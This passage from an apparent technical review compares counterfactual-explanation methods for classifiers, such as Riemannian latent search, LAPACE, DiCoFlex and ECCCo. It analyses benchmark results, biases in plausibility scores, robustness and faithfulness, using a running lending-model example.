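An ordinary latent search treats a step of length 0.1 as equally small everywhere, even if it leads into a gap in the data. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that this is why such searches stray from the data. They note that a VAE's latent space is usually very simple and that most of the data's complexity is in the decoder, so they measure each step by how much it changes the decoder's output.

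Their decoder adds random noise to its output, $x=\mu(z)+\sigma(z)\,\varepsilon$, where $\mu(z)$ is the average record for the code $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ is the decoder's uncertainty about each feature. The squared length of a small step $dz$ is

$$dz^\top M(z)\,dz,\qquad M(z)=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ contain the derivatives of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The first term measures how far the average record moves, and the second how much the uncertainty changes. They design $\sigma$ to be small near the codes of training examples and to rise steeply away from them, so a step into an empty region counts as very long.

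The search then follows $M^{-1}\nabla_z f$ instead of $\nabla_z f$. Suppose a step along the second latent coordinate leads towards a gap, and $M$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. A gradient of $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0.01)$, so the search moves almost entirely along the first coordinate. This helps only if a path around the gap exists. The lender's decoder $(z,z)$ has only one latent coordinate, so any path from refusal to approval has to cross any gap between them.

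Pegios and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a curved surface with a hole in the middle. With both a VAE and a flow, ordinary gradient steps went through the hole, while their Riemannian steps went around it. This is compatible with the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues, which concerns steps away from the surface, because a path through the hole can still follow the surface as it would have continued if the data had no hole.

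They also ran both kinds of search on census data, for 7,859 people whom a neural network had correctly classified as low-income. Each search took a fixed number of steps. The table gives the share of people whose class changed and the average distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training example.

| Steps | Class changed, ordinary | Class changed, Riemannian | Distance to data, ordinary | Distance to data, Riemannian |
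|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 99% | 97% | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The ordinary search moves further from the data with every step, so comparing the searches after a fixed number of steps puts it at a disadvantage, since it could have stopped earlier. But when Pegios and colleagues compared the first counterfactuals to reach the same confidence, the Riemannian ones were still closer to the data. Adding a penalty for distance from the query, as REVISE does, cut the ordinary search's distance from the data after 100 steps from 0.33 to 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the Riemannian search with the same penalty. On a second dataset about credit, the Riemannian search had only a small advantage. After 100 steps without the penalty, its distance was 0.021, compared with 0.026 for the ordinary search, and it changed the class of 92% of people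 instead of all of them.

The method depends on a decoder that can estimate where its output is uncertain. Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that existing techniques for estimating this uncertainty work only in low-dimensional latent spaces, and theirs had five dimensions. Calculating the derivatives also requires a lot of computation for large networks.

### Fixed targets and densities among the codes

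A program can also move the code towards a known target instead of running a gradient search. *CeFlow* (2023) encodes tabular data with a flow, averages the codes of each class, and shifts the query's code by a scaled vector from its own class's average to that of the desired class. The shift takes almost no time, but it depends on the classes and not on what is unusual about the query.

LAPACE, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, gives every class several targets. Their autoencoder assigns each class its own clusters of codes, five per class in the main tests. It learns from the classes that the classifier predicts, so the clusters reflect the model under explanation. For a query with code $z_x$ and a cluster of the desired class with centre $z_c$, LAPACE decodes points along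 the line

$$(1-\tau)\,z_x+\tau z_c,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1,$$

and asks the classifier which of them have the desired class. The user can choose an early point, close to the query, or a later one that is more typical of the class.

In the lender example, a centre might decode to $(0.8,0.8)$, near the average approved customer. The path follows the diagonal, crosses the boundary at $(0,0)$ and ends 2.55 from the applicant. The endpoint comfortably passes both of the lender's rules. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, every decoded centre had the intended class and kept it when the classifier was retrained.

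LAPACE's counterfactuals also had the best Local Outlier Factor on all four datasets, better than real nearest neighbours. A nearest unlike neighbour is often unusual for its class, while LAPACE's endpoints are cluster centres, which are typical by design. But every applicant gets the same few endpoints, regardless of why she was refused. Jiang and colleagues count this as perfect robustness to changes in the input, but it is also a reason to show people an earlier point on the path.

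They checked the autoencoder separately by training new classifiers on artificial records it had generated. On the two datasets with only numerical features, these classifiers were at most about 3 percentage points less accurate on real data than classifiers trained on real records. On datasets with many categorical features, the gap was 6 to 13 points. The autoencoder had therefore missed some of the structure in those datasets, even though the counterfactuals scored well individually.

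Adding a density score for the codes can also improve a latent search. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) presents PLACE, which uses the stopping penalty from PPCEF for the prediction and a flow to estimate the density of the desired class's codes. Two further terms keep the code and the picture's appearance close to the original. The researchers compared PLACE with REVISE and CLARITY on portraits, where the task was to change whether the person appears to smile. All three methods always changed the class.

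| Method | Log-density of the codes (higher is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Perceptual distance from the original (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | -1909 | 443 | 0.95 |
| PLACE | -1951 | 124 | 0.21 |
| CLARITY | -2210 | 105 | 0.24 |

The density scores that Lenkiewicz and colleagues present as evidence for their method did not track picture quality on the portraits. REVISE had the highest density and by far the worst pictures, while CLARITY had the lowest density and the pictures closest to real ones by the Fréchet distance. This can happen because the flow scores codes, and a code in a dense region can still decode to a poor picture. On handwritten digits PLACE had the best density, at $-121$ against $-134$ and $-136$, but PLACE optimises density.

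Recent image generators build a picture gradually out of random noise, so there is no single code to adjust. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) works with such generators and uses the classifier's gradients to guide the whole sequence of intermediate states. Its intermediate states have the form

$$z_t=a_t z_0+b_t\,\epsilon,$$

where $z_0$ is the code of the finished picture, $\epsilon$ is noise, and the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of each the state contains. Because the generator continues to process the code after each change, it can correct some changes that would have led to an unrealistic picture. It can rely on a large pretrained model, which may know far more about pictures in general than about the particular data behind the classifier.

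### Training a generator on nearest neighbours

DiCoFlex, by Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, combines generation with retrieval. For each training example $x$, the program finds the $K$ nearest examples that the classifier puts in the target class $y'$, and picks one of them at random as the counterfactual $x'$. A flow learns to produce such counterfactuals by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x'\mid x,y')\bigr],$$

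where $p_\theta(x'\mid x,y')$ is the density that the flow assigns to $x'$ for this query and class. After training, the user enters a new query and the flow generates as many counterfactuals as she wants. It needs neither the classifier nor the training records at this stage.

During training, the program also varies how it measures distance. With the distance $\bigl(\sum_j|x_j-x'_j|^p\bigr)^{1/p}$ and $p=0.01$, the nearest neighbours are those that differ in few features, while $p=2$ gives straight-line distance. The flow receives $p$ as an input, so the user can ask for sparser counterfactuals without retraining it. A second input marks features that should stay the same, and the neighbour search weights differences in those features much more heavily.

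Furman and colleagues argue against simply returning the neighbours because retrieval depends on the number of training examples and cannot generalise to new cases. The second point seems too strong, because a nearest-neighbour search works for a new applicant. However, retrieval can only return customers in the training data, and with few records the $K$ nearest may be far away or nearly identical. The flow can produce points between them, and its answers change smoothly as the query changes. It also generally avoids showing the applicant another customer's complete record, although a flow can memorise records.

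DiCoFlex is much faster than other generators. It took 0.12 seconds for 100 queries, while DiCE and REVISE took more than 1,000 seconds. But it is not clearly faster than retrieval, which was the fastest method in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

In exchange, DiCoFlex no longer guarantees that each counterfactual is valid or lies in the support of the data. For example, the real neighbour at $(0.1,0.05)$ has a score of 0.3. If the flow adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of her features, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the lender would refuse roughly one in four of the generated customers. The generated customers would also lie further from the diagonal than real ones. Running the classifier on every result can identify the refusals, but identifying the customers who are too far from the diagonal requires one of the imperfect plausibility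 scores.

The tests suggest that invalid counterfactuals are a smaller problem than implausible ones. On five datasets, the classifier gave the counterfactuals from the standard version of DiCoFlex an average probability of about 97% or more for the desired class. The reported validity of 100% is harder to interpret, because Furman and colleagues seem to have generated up to 100 candidates per query and kept ten valid ones. DiCoFlex's counterfactuals were more plausible by Local Outlier Factor than those from DiCE and C-CHVAE on four datasets, and less plausible than both on the fifth. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that DiCoFlex can produce points outside the distribution, more often with $p=2$ than with $p=0.01$.

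DiCoFlex also doesn't guarantee that a feature the user marks as fixed will stay unchanged. On the census data, 83% of its counterfactuals changed the person's age when age was allowed to vary, and 7% still did when the user had marked it as fixed. Retrieval could enforce the rule exactly by excluding everyone of a different age, but the nearest person left might be much further away.

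## Which approach does better when they are compared?

Designers of new generators usually compare them with a few other methods and often leave out the simplest, which is to return an unedited real record. The 2022 benchmark by Brughmans and colleagues includes it and is the fullest direct comparison of real and constructed counterfactuals, although they designed some of the methods tested. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each of 40 public two-class datasets, then had each of ten algorithms explain 200 held-out cases per model, for a total of 160,000 requests.

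NICE(none) and the What-If Tool's search both return a real training example unchanged. NICE(spars), NICE(prox) and NICE(plaus) are the hybrid versions for sparsity, proximity and plausibility. Brughmans and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of Keane and Smyth's case-based method. Of the remaining four, DiCE is designed to produce diverse counterfactuals, CFproto is Van Looveren and Klaise's method, GeCo uses a genetic algorithm, and SEDC replaces feature values with their average or most common value.

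For each query, Brughmans and colleagues ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10. The table gives average ranks for distance to the five nearest training points and for proximity. Cross-model robustness is the share of one model's counterfactuals that the other model also puts in the desired class. Coverage is the share of queries for which the algorithm found a valid counterfactual. Each cell gives the neural network's figure first, then the forest's.

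| Algorithm | Distance to data (rank) | Proximity (rank) | Cross-model robustness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 1.92 / 1.77 | 5.10 / 4.56 | 94.3% / 80.9% | 100% / 100% |
| What-If Tool | 1.96 / 1.81 | 5.34 / 4.88 | 85.6% / 78.7% | 100% / 100% |
| NICE(plaus) | 2.76 / 2.54 | 3.48 / 3.16 | 81.3% / 69.6% | 100% / 100% |
| NICE(spars) | 3.86 / 3.90 | 1.86 / 1.63 | 68.3% / 64.4% | 100% / 100% |
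| NICE(prox) | 3.92 / 3.88 | 1.72 / 1.63 | 68.7% / 62.8% | 100% / 100% |
| GeCo | 5.76 / 6.22 | 7.95 / 7.89 | 47.6% / 42.2% | 49.4% / 39.4% |
| SEDC | 5.82 / 5.60 | 4.10 / 4.24 | 45.6% / 50.3% | 78.4% / 72.0% |
| CFproto | 6.02 / 6.10 | 4.08 / 4.52 | 43.5% / 44.7% | 76.7% / 68.2% |
| Case-based method | 6.45 / 6.49 | 5.34 / 5.85 | 43.4% / 40.4% | 62.7% / 48.3% |
| DiCE | 6.92 / 6.76 | 4.85 / 5.50 | 54.9% / 76.0% | 70.1% / 63.3% |

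The retrieved examples were closest to the data with both models, and two of the hybrids were closest to the query. This expected trade-off held only among the retrieved examples and their hybrids. The other five algorithms ranked behind all three hybrids on both measures, so their counterfactuals were both less plausible and farther from the query.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. In one example from the census data, the query is a 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) change only her capital gains, to $5,178. NICE(plaus) also changes her age to 54. The real neighbour has the same capital gains and age as the NICE(plaus) counterfactual, but works 50 hours a week. It is the furthest of the four from the query, but still matches her on ten of the 13 features.

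### Missing answers and memorised records

The coverage figures in the table come from the benchmark's tables, but its text gives lower ones for GeCo, 32.4% and 35.5%. An algorithm that found no counterfactual for a query got the worst rank for that query. Five algorithms always found one, so the worst rank was between 6 and 10, depending on how the benchmark ranked ties. For the neural network queries where DiCE found a counterfactual, its average rank on distance to the data must therefore be between about 5.6 and 7.3, so its last place is not just a result of missing counterfactuals.

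The robustness percentages exclude queries for which a method found no counterfactual. With the forest, DiCE found a counterfactual for only 63.3% of queries, and 76.0% of those counterfactuals were also valid for the neural network. If failed queries had been included, the robustness figure could not have exceeded 63.3%. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that DiCE produced a counterfactual valid for both models for about 48% of queries, compared with 80.9% for NICE(none). The 76.0% figure is relevant to an applicant who already has a counterfactual from DiCE, while the 48% figure is relevant to a bank that has to explain every refusal.

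DiCE and CFproto were also at a disadvantage because Brughmans and colleagues ran them without the model's gradients, which both can use. They did this to give every algorithm the same access to the model. It makes no difference for a random forest, which has no useful gradients, but a bank explaining its own neural network would have them. Without gradients, DiCE took over two minutes per explanation for the study's neural network and more than half an hour for its random forest, while NICE(none) took 4 and 62 milliseconds. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that gradients would have made DiCE and CFproto faster. Gradients might also have helped them find more or better counterfactuals.

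The robustness of NICE(none) may also be overstated. The forest checks counterfactuals that come from the neural network, and forests often fit the labels of their training records almost perfectly. NICE(none) returns only training records labeled with the desired class, so the forest agrees partly because it was trained on those same records and labels.

This would also explain the results for the What-If Tool, which differs from NICE(none) mainly in keeping misclassified examples. A forest that repeats the recorded labels will classify those examples differently from the network, and the What-If Tool scored 8.7 points lower than NICE(none) on the network's counterfactuals. The gap was only 2.2 points on the forest's counterfactuals, where dropping misclassified examples should change little because a forest misclassifies few of its own training records. The 80.9% for the forest's counterfactuals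 is probably a better guide to how often a real neighbour would stay valid with a model that hasn't memorised it.

Brughmans and colleagues count a difference of more than 0.151 in average rank as statistically significant. The standard formula gives this threshold if all 8,000 queries per model are treated as independent, but queries from one dataset share the same model and training records. Bobek and colleagues, who compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets, counted each dataset once. Doing the same for the NICE benchmark would raise its threshold to 2.14. NICE(none)'s lead over DiCE on distance to the data is well above that threshold, but its lead over NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) is slightly below it. The benchmark's 40 datasets are also not all independent. "Chess" and "kr_vs_kp" both have 3,196 records, 36 features and the same balance of classes, and "diabetes" and "pima" also match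 each other on all three.

### A broader benchmark without the neighbour

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. It covers more recent generators but includes neither NICE nor a plain nearest-neighbour search. All methods used the same data splits, preprocessing and models, since differences in any of these can make one method look better than another. Ten of the methods explain individual predictions, and the other four look for changes that work for a group of people or for everyone. To measure plausibility, Furman and colleagues trained a normalising flow on each training split and computed the log-density of each counterfactual under it.

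No method was best on every measure in the main results for individual explanations, which cover seven methods on seven classification datasets. C-CHVAE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, and PPCEF, which is guided by a normalizing flow's density estimate, reliably changed the class and reached high densities. CADEX, a search for adversarial examples with added constraints, produced the counterfactuals closest to the query, but they had lower densities and often failed to change the class on datasets with both numerical and categorical features. DiCE changed the fewest features, but its counterfactuals also had lower densities.

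The results are harder to interpret for SACE, a case-based method that Furman and colleagues credit to Keane and Smyth. Its counterfactuals were much further from the query than those of the other methods. Furman and colleagues conclude that SACE stayed closest to the data manifold, but they don't say which score shows this. Their discussion of the density results singles out PPCEF and C-CHVAE instead. Both statements could be true if SACE did best on an outlier score. In the NICE benchmark, the implementation of Keane and Smyth's method came ninth out of ten on distance to the data. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from differences between the implementations, and some from the missing answers that counted against the method in the NICE benchmark.

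### Scores that favour some methods

The ranking of methods depends much more on the choice of plausibility score than on the choice of distance. Brughmans and colleagues found that rankings from four proximity measures all correlated above 0.9, while rankings from four plausibility scores correlated at only 0.45 to 0.75. With the forest, DiCE ranked last on distance to the five nearest training points but fourth on IM1, the ratio of reconstruction errors from two autoencoders.

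Distance to the training data favours retrieval because a training record is at distance zero from itself. Suppose the nearest other records are all about 0.4 away, as can easily happen with many features. A new customer from the same population then has an average distance of 0.4 to her five nearest training points. A customer already in the training data has an average of 0.32, because one of the five is her own record. If the score uses only the nearest point, the existing customer scores zero. NICE(none) and the What-If Tool had this advantage unless the program excluded the record itself. They also did best on IM1 and IM2, which use autoencoders instead of distances to neighbours, so the advantage explains only part of their lead. But the autoencoders may also reconstruct the records they trained on unusually well.

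Researchers still commonly score counterfactuals against the training data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures closeness as the average distance to the nearest training points and treats lower values as better. The distance ratio that Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2019 has a more sensible target of about 1, because a retrieved record, at distance zero, is closer to the training data than a new person would normally be.

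A generator can also be evaluated on the same score it optimises. NICE(plaus) uses an autoencoder's error to guide its search. On that score it was roughly level with NICE(none), with ranks of 3.27 against 3.10 for the network and 2.88 against 2.91 for the forest. It was behind NICE(none) on the other three plausibility scores with both models. Brughmans and colleagues had expected the autoencoder's error to favour NICE(plaus), so they added the other scores.

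PPCEF has the same advantage in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, which scored the results with the same type of flow that guides PPCEF's search. If such flows overestimate the density of some empty region, PPCEF can end up there and still get a good score. Furman and colleagues justify their choice of flow by citing the paper that introduced PPCEF, which two of them co-wrote. The high densities for C-CHVAE are stronger evidence, since its search doesn't use a flow.

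Density scores can also favor the class average over real records. Suppose the desired class has 20 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The log-density falls by half the squared distance from the class average, and a typical member's squared distance is about 20. The log-density at a typical member is therefore about 10 lower than at the average, which makes the density about 22,000 times lower. If a generator showed the average point to every applicant, its output would score better than almost any real record, although real people are hardly ever average in all 20 features.

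LAPACE's fixed endpoints seem to benefit from a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues found that the endpoints' Local Outlier Factors were often below 1, and present this as evidence of the greatest plausibility. But a score below 1 shows only that a point lies in a denser region than its neighbours, which doesn't make it more realistic than an ordinary record.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) averages the distance to many training examples of the desired class, so that one unusual neighbour can't produce a good score. A retrieved record no longer scores zero, but a point in an empty region can score better than a real member of the class. If the class consists of three small groups of equal size at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1, a real member is on average about 0.67 from the rest of the class, while the empty centre of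 the triangle is only 0.58 from each group.

### What a fair test needs

To reduce these biases, testers should fit the plausibility score to real records that the model, the generator and the retrieval search have not used. A retrieved customer's own record is then not in the reference data. No method in the test should optimise that score. Testers should also score further real records to see what values to expect, so that a counterfactual gets no credit for looking more typical than real people do. The methods compared should include an unedited nearest unlike neighbour, to show whether constructing a point was worth the effort.

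Several recent tests meet some of these conditions. In *P²CE*, de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) tested a method of the same name that searches a grid of possible changes and rejects points that an Isolation Forest classifies as outliers. They fitted this forest to the training data, but judged the results with a stronger version fitted to held-out test data. They set the cut-off on the assumption that 5% of real records are outliers, which provides a baseline for the results. When the methods returned several counterfactuals per person, 1% to 11% of P²CE's were outliers, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 20% to 93% of DiCE's.

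For one person in the census data who works 30 hours a week, all four of DiCE's counterfactuals were outliers, and two had a 97-hour week. P²CE's three counterfactuals were not outliers, though all required the person to get married. The test still somewhat favours P²CE, because the forest used to guide its search is closely related to the one used to evaluate the results, and both may fail to flag the same implausible points. In a simpler test with one counterfactual per person, P²CE also had fewer outliers than NICE, but de Oliveira and colleagues did not include the unedited neighbour.

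With simulated data, the tester knows the true density instead of having to estimate it. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *CountARFactuals*, trained models on 5,000 simulated records and gave the counterfactual methods 5,000 new records from the same distribution. Their two generators use adversarial random forests, which produce artificial records and improve them until a forest can no longer distinguish them from real ones. On average, the counterfactuals from these generators had a higher true density than those from NICE and two older methods. Dandl and colleagues used a version of NICE that keeps copying features until it reaches the real neighbour, but they reported all its results together, without a separate figure for the neighbour.

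In the simulation, they could also test the scores against the true density. The median rank correlation was 0.84 for the density estimate from their forests and 0.69 for distance to the nearest record. Distance is therefore informative but fairly rough, even when the reference data are new. The true density has no estimation error but still favours central points, so a point's density should be compared with the densities of real records.

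### Recent tests with an unedited neighbour

Some tests from 2025 and 2026 include a plain nearest neighbour, though not always under that name. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) lists FACE as a baseline but describes it as returning the nearest training example of the target class, and omits the path through real examples that defines FACE. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses FACE as its source of real examples. The better variant of its own method matched FACE on plausibility for some datasets, but the plausibility score again depends on distance. The software library *RobustX* (2025) includes a nearest-neighbour search, but its example comparison measures only validity, proximity and robustness, not plausibility.

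In Jiang and colleagues' tests of LAPACE, the unedited neighbour was among the best methods on proximity, but it did rather badly on proximity in the NICE benchmark. The difference probably comes from which methods it was compared with. The LAPACE tests compared it mostly with methods that stay among the data or move further into the desired class, and included no hybrids. A method's rank therefore depends a lot on which other methods are in the test.

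The most detailed recent results for an unedited neighbour concern robustness. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) generated counterfactuals for five neural networks on each of four datasets and checked each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. Some versions had new starting weights, different training data or a different architecture, and others had only slightly altered weights. The table shows the average share of valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, with the distance from the query in brackets.

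| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search of Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest training example | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
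| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |

The nearest training example was much more robust than the plain gradient search on every dataset, but it was not the most robust option. RNCE, the filter from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, accepts only training examples that withstand small changes to the model's weights. It raised robustness to at least 97.9%, and its counterfactuals were only 1% to 19% further from the query than the nearest example. A bank that wants to show real records can therefore get considerably more robust counterfactuals by choosing slightly more distant records.

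Some constructed counterfactuals were both more robust than the nearest training example and closer to the query. BetaRCE starts with Growing Spheres and then searches for a nearby point that gets the desired prediction from most of a set of retrained models. Its counterfactuals did better on both measures on diabetes and wine quality. So did those of APΔS on wine quality and HELOC, where they were less than half as far from the query as the nearest training example. APΔS tests each candidate on many slightly altered copies of the network, but its robustness varied widely with the type of change. On breast cancer, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights and only 11% survived training from new starting weights.

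Kostrzewa and Zięba also report an overall robustness figure that counts missing and invalid counterfactuals as failures. On wine quality, another method, ROAR-LIME, had a robustness of 93.1% among its valid counterfactuals, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid. Its overall robustness was therefore 67.8%, well below the neighbour's 82.0%. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not measure plausibility, so it is unclear whether the BetaRCE and APΔS counterfactuals that beat the neighbour on both distance and robustness resemble any real case.

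## Is a counterfactual near the data a better explanation?

Closeness to the data, which most of the comparisons so far count in a counterfactual's favour, can be a drawback for an auditor. Suppose she wants to know whether the lender approves applicants with $4x_1-2x_2\ge 0$, which penalises spending, or with $x_1+x_2\ge 0$, which rewards it. A latent search with the decoder $(z,z)$ cannot distinguish the rules, because a decoded customer scores $2z$ under both and the search ends at $(0,0)$ either way. The closest counterfactuals differ between the rules. Under the rule that penalises spending, the refused applicant's closest counterfactual is $(-0.6,-1.2)$, and the drop in spending reveals the penalty.

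But the applicant needs a change she can make that will still get her the loan next year. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it serves a purpose, and define a measure of success for each of five purposes. Three matter most for counterfactuals. Auditing succeeds if it leads to a better model, advice succeeds if people follow it and benefit, and teaching succeeds if people can later apply what they learned without help.

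### Plausible or faithful?

An auditor looks for a model's faults, and some of them lie where there are no data. A search that stays near real customers will rarely enter the isolated regions of a random forest that produce unjustified counterfactuals. These faults can still do harm because people respond to a model. Once applicants learn that low spending wins approval, some will report lower spending, and the lender will start to receive applications unlike any in its records.

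In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Patrick Altmeyer and three co-authors describe a related risk. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. The gradient search of Wachter and colleagues returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A second method, which searches for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, returned a plausible seven. The network classified all three pictures as sevens with high confidence. Someone who saw only the REVISE picture would think the network had learned well what a seven looks like, although the picture's plausibility may have come from the autoencoder.

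They therefore distinguish plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones. A counterfactual for the target class $y^+$ is plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid y^+)$, the real distribution of that class. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, the distribution that the model with parameters $\theta$ has learned for the class. A valid counterfactual can lack either property or both.

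*Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns that the generative models behind realistic counterfactual images often make the explanations unfaithful. But researchers do not agree on what "faithful" means. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts a counterfactual as faithful only if it is a realistic image, its close neighbours on the data manifold also have the new class, and the change runs almost at right angles to the decision boundary.

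On the lender's original model these conditions conflict. The change to $(-0.6,-1.2)$ is perpendicular to the boundary but moves away from the data. The change to the real neighbour at $(0.1,0.05)$ stays among the data, but the cosine of its angle with the weights is only 0.34, and the definition requires about 1. Only a model whose weights point along the data can have faithful counterfactuals in this sense. An auditor of any other model would find none, so she would know that something is wrong but not what it is.

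### How ECCCo searches

ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer and his co-authors propose, tries to find out what the model has learned without training a second one. It relies on the model's energy, which is minus the raw score that the network gives to a class before turning the scores into probabilities. Low energy means that the network strongly associates an input with the class. To sample from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, one starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, plus some random noise $r_j$:

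$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j.$$

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from such samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

ECCCo itself does not need the samples. Its search minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(x'),y^+\bigr)+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\Omega(x').$$

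The first two terms come from Wachter and colleagues, and the third favours low energy. The last uses conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels. One first measures how badly the classifier's scores fit the true labels of held-out records. The set for a new input then leaves out only the labels that fit worse than, say, 90% of those true labels did. The penalty $\Omega$ discourages inputs whose set has more than one label, so it guards against ambiguous points but not necessarily against unusual ones. The lender's model was 99% confident at $(0.32,-1.66)$, so its set there would probably contain only "approve".

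The table gives results for house prices in California. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned to generate realistic examples. Lower is better in every column.

| Search | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
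| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and by far the least plausible. With the joint energy models, they were more faithful and more plausible than those from the plain gradient search, and REVISE's were just as faithful as ECCCo's. The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility therefore mostly disappears when the model has learned the data well. The comparison favours ECCCo somewhat, because its search lowers the same energy that produces the samples for the faithfulness score. Nearly all of ECCCo's faithfulness came from the energy term, since removing the conformal penalty only changed its unfaithfulness on the ordinary networks from 3.69 to 3.70.

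From results like these, *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* concludes that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned realistic explanations for the data. The lender's two rules fit this. If we take the energy of approval to be minus the score, every term of the objective except the distance pushes the applicant along the weight vector. With squared distance and $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, the energy term alone moves the refused applicant from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,-2)$ under the original rule, which is thirty standard deviations off the diagonal. Under the alternative rule, the search stays on the diagonal, so an auditor could tell the two rules apart.

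But two models can make the same decisions and have different energies. A network's class probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every class changes the energy without changing any prediction. Suppose the lender's network has one score for approval and one for refusal, and someone adds $-50(x_2-x_1)^2$ to both. The network still approves $(-0.6,-1.2)$ and every other point it approved before, but its energy now rises steeply away from the diagonal, exactly as it would if the network had learned that the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.1. ECCCo would then return a realistic customer, and the auditor would miss the penalty on spending.

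Something like this may have happened in the experiments. On a second dataset, about credit, the plain gradient search, which depends only on the predictions, had an implausibility of 0.95 with both kinds of model. ECCCo's implausibility fell from 2.13 to 0.78 with the joint energy models. These models had apparently learned where the data lie without moving their decision boundaries to more sensible places. If so, ECCCo shows faithfully what a model has learned about its inputs, but an auditor who wants to know which strange inputs the model would approve still needs a search without an energy term.

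### Changing the model instead of the search

Once an audit has found that a model's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, the lender can try to repair the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, run a counterfactual search during training and use the results to correct the network. In each round they draw some training examples, pick a different class for each at random, and search for a counterfactual against the network as it currently is. The network then learns by minimising

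$$\mathrm{loss}(x,y)+\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)\bigr]+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathrm{loss}(x'_{\mathrm{early}},y)+\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}R.$$

The term in square brackets compares a finished counterfactual $x'$ with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. Minimising it makes the network associate the real example more strongly with the class and the counterfactual less strongly. The next term is a form of adversarial training. It uses points from early in the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the network to keep their original label. $R$ keeps the energies from growing without limit.

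For the lender, take $x^+=(0.8,0.8)$, near the average approved customer, and $x'=(-0.6,-1.2)$. With a single linear score, a gradient step of size 1 on the bracketed term adds $x^+-x'$ to the weights:

$$(4,-2)+(1.4,\,2.0)=(5.4,\,0).$$

One step removes the penalty on spending. Repeating the step with the new closest counterfactual each time brings the ratio of the two weights towards 1, and the closest counterfactual eventually lies on the diagonal. A network with a separate score for each class has more freedom, and could partly satisfy this term by changing its energy without changing its decisions.

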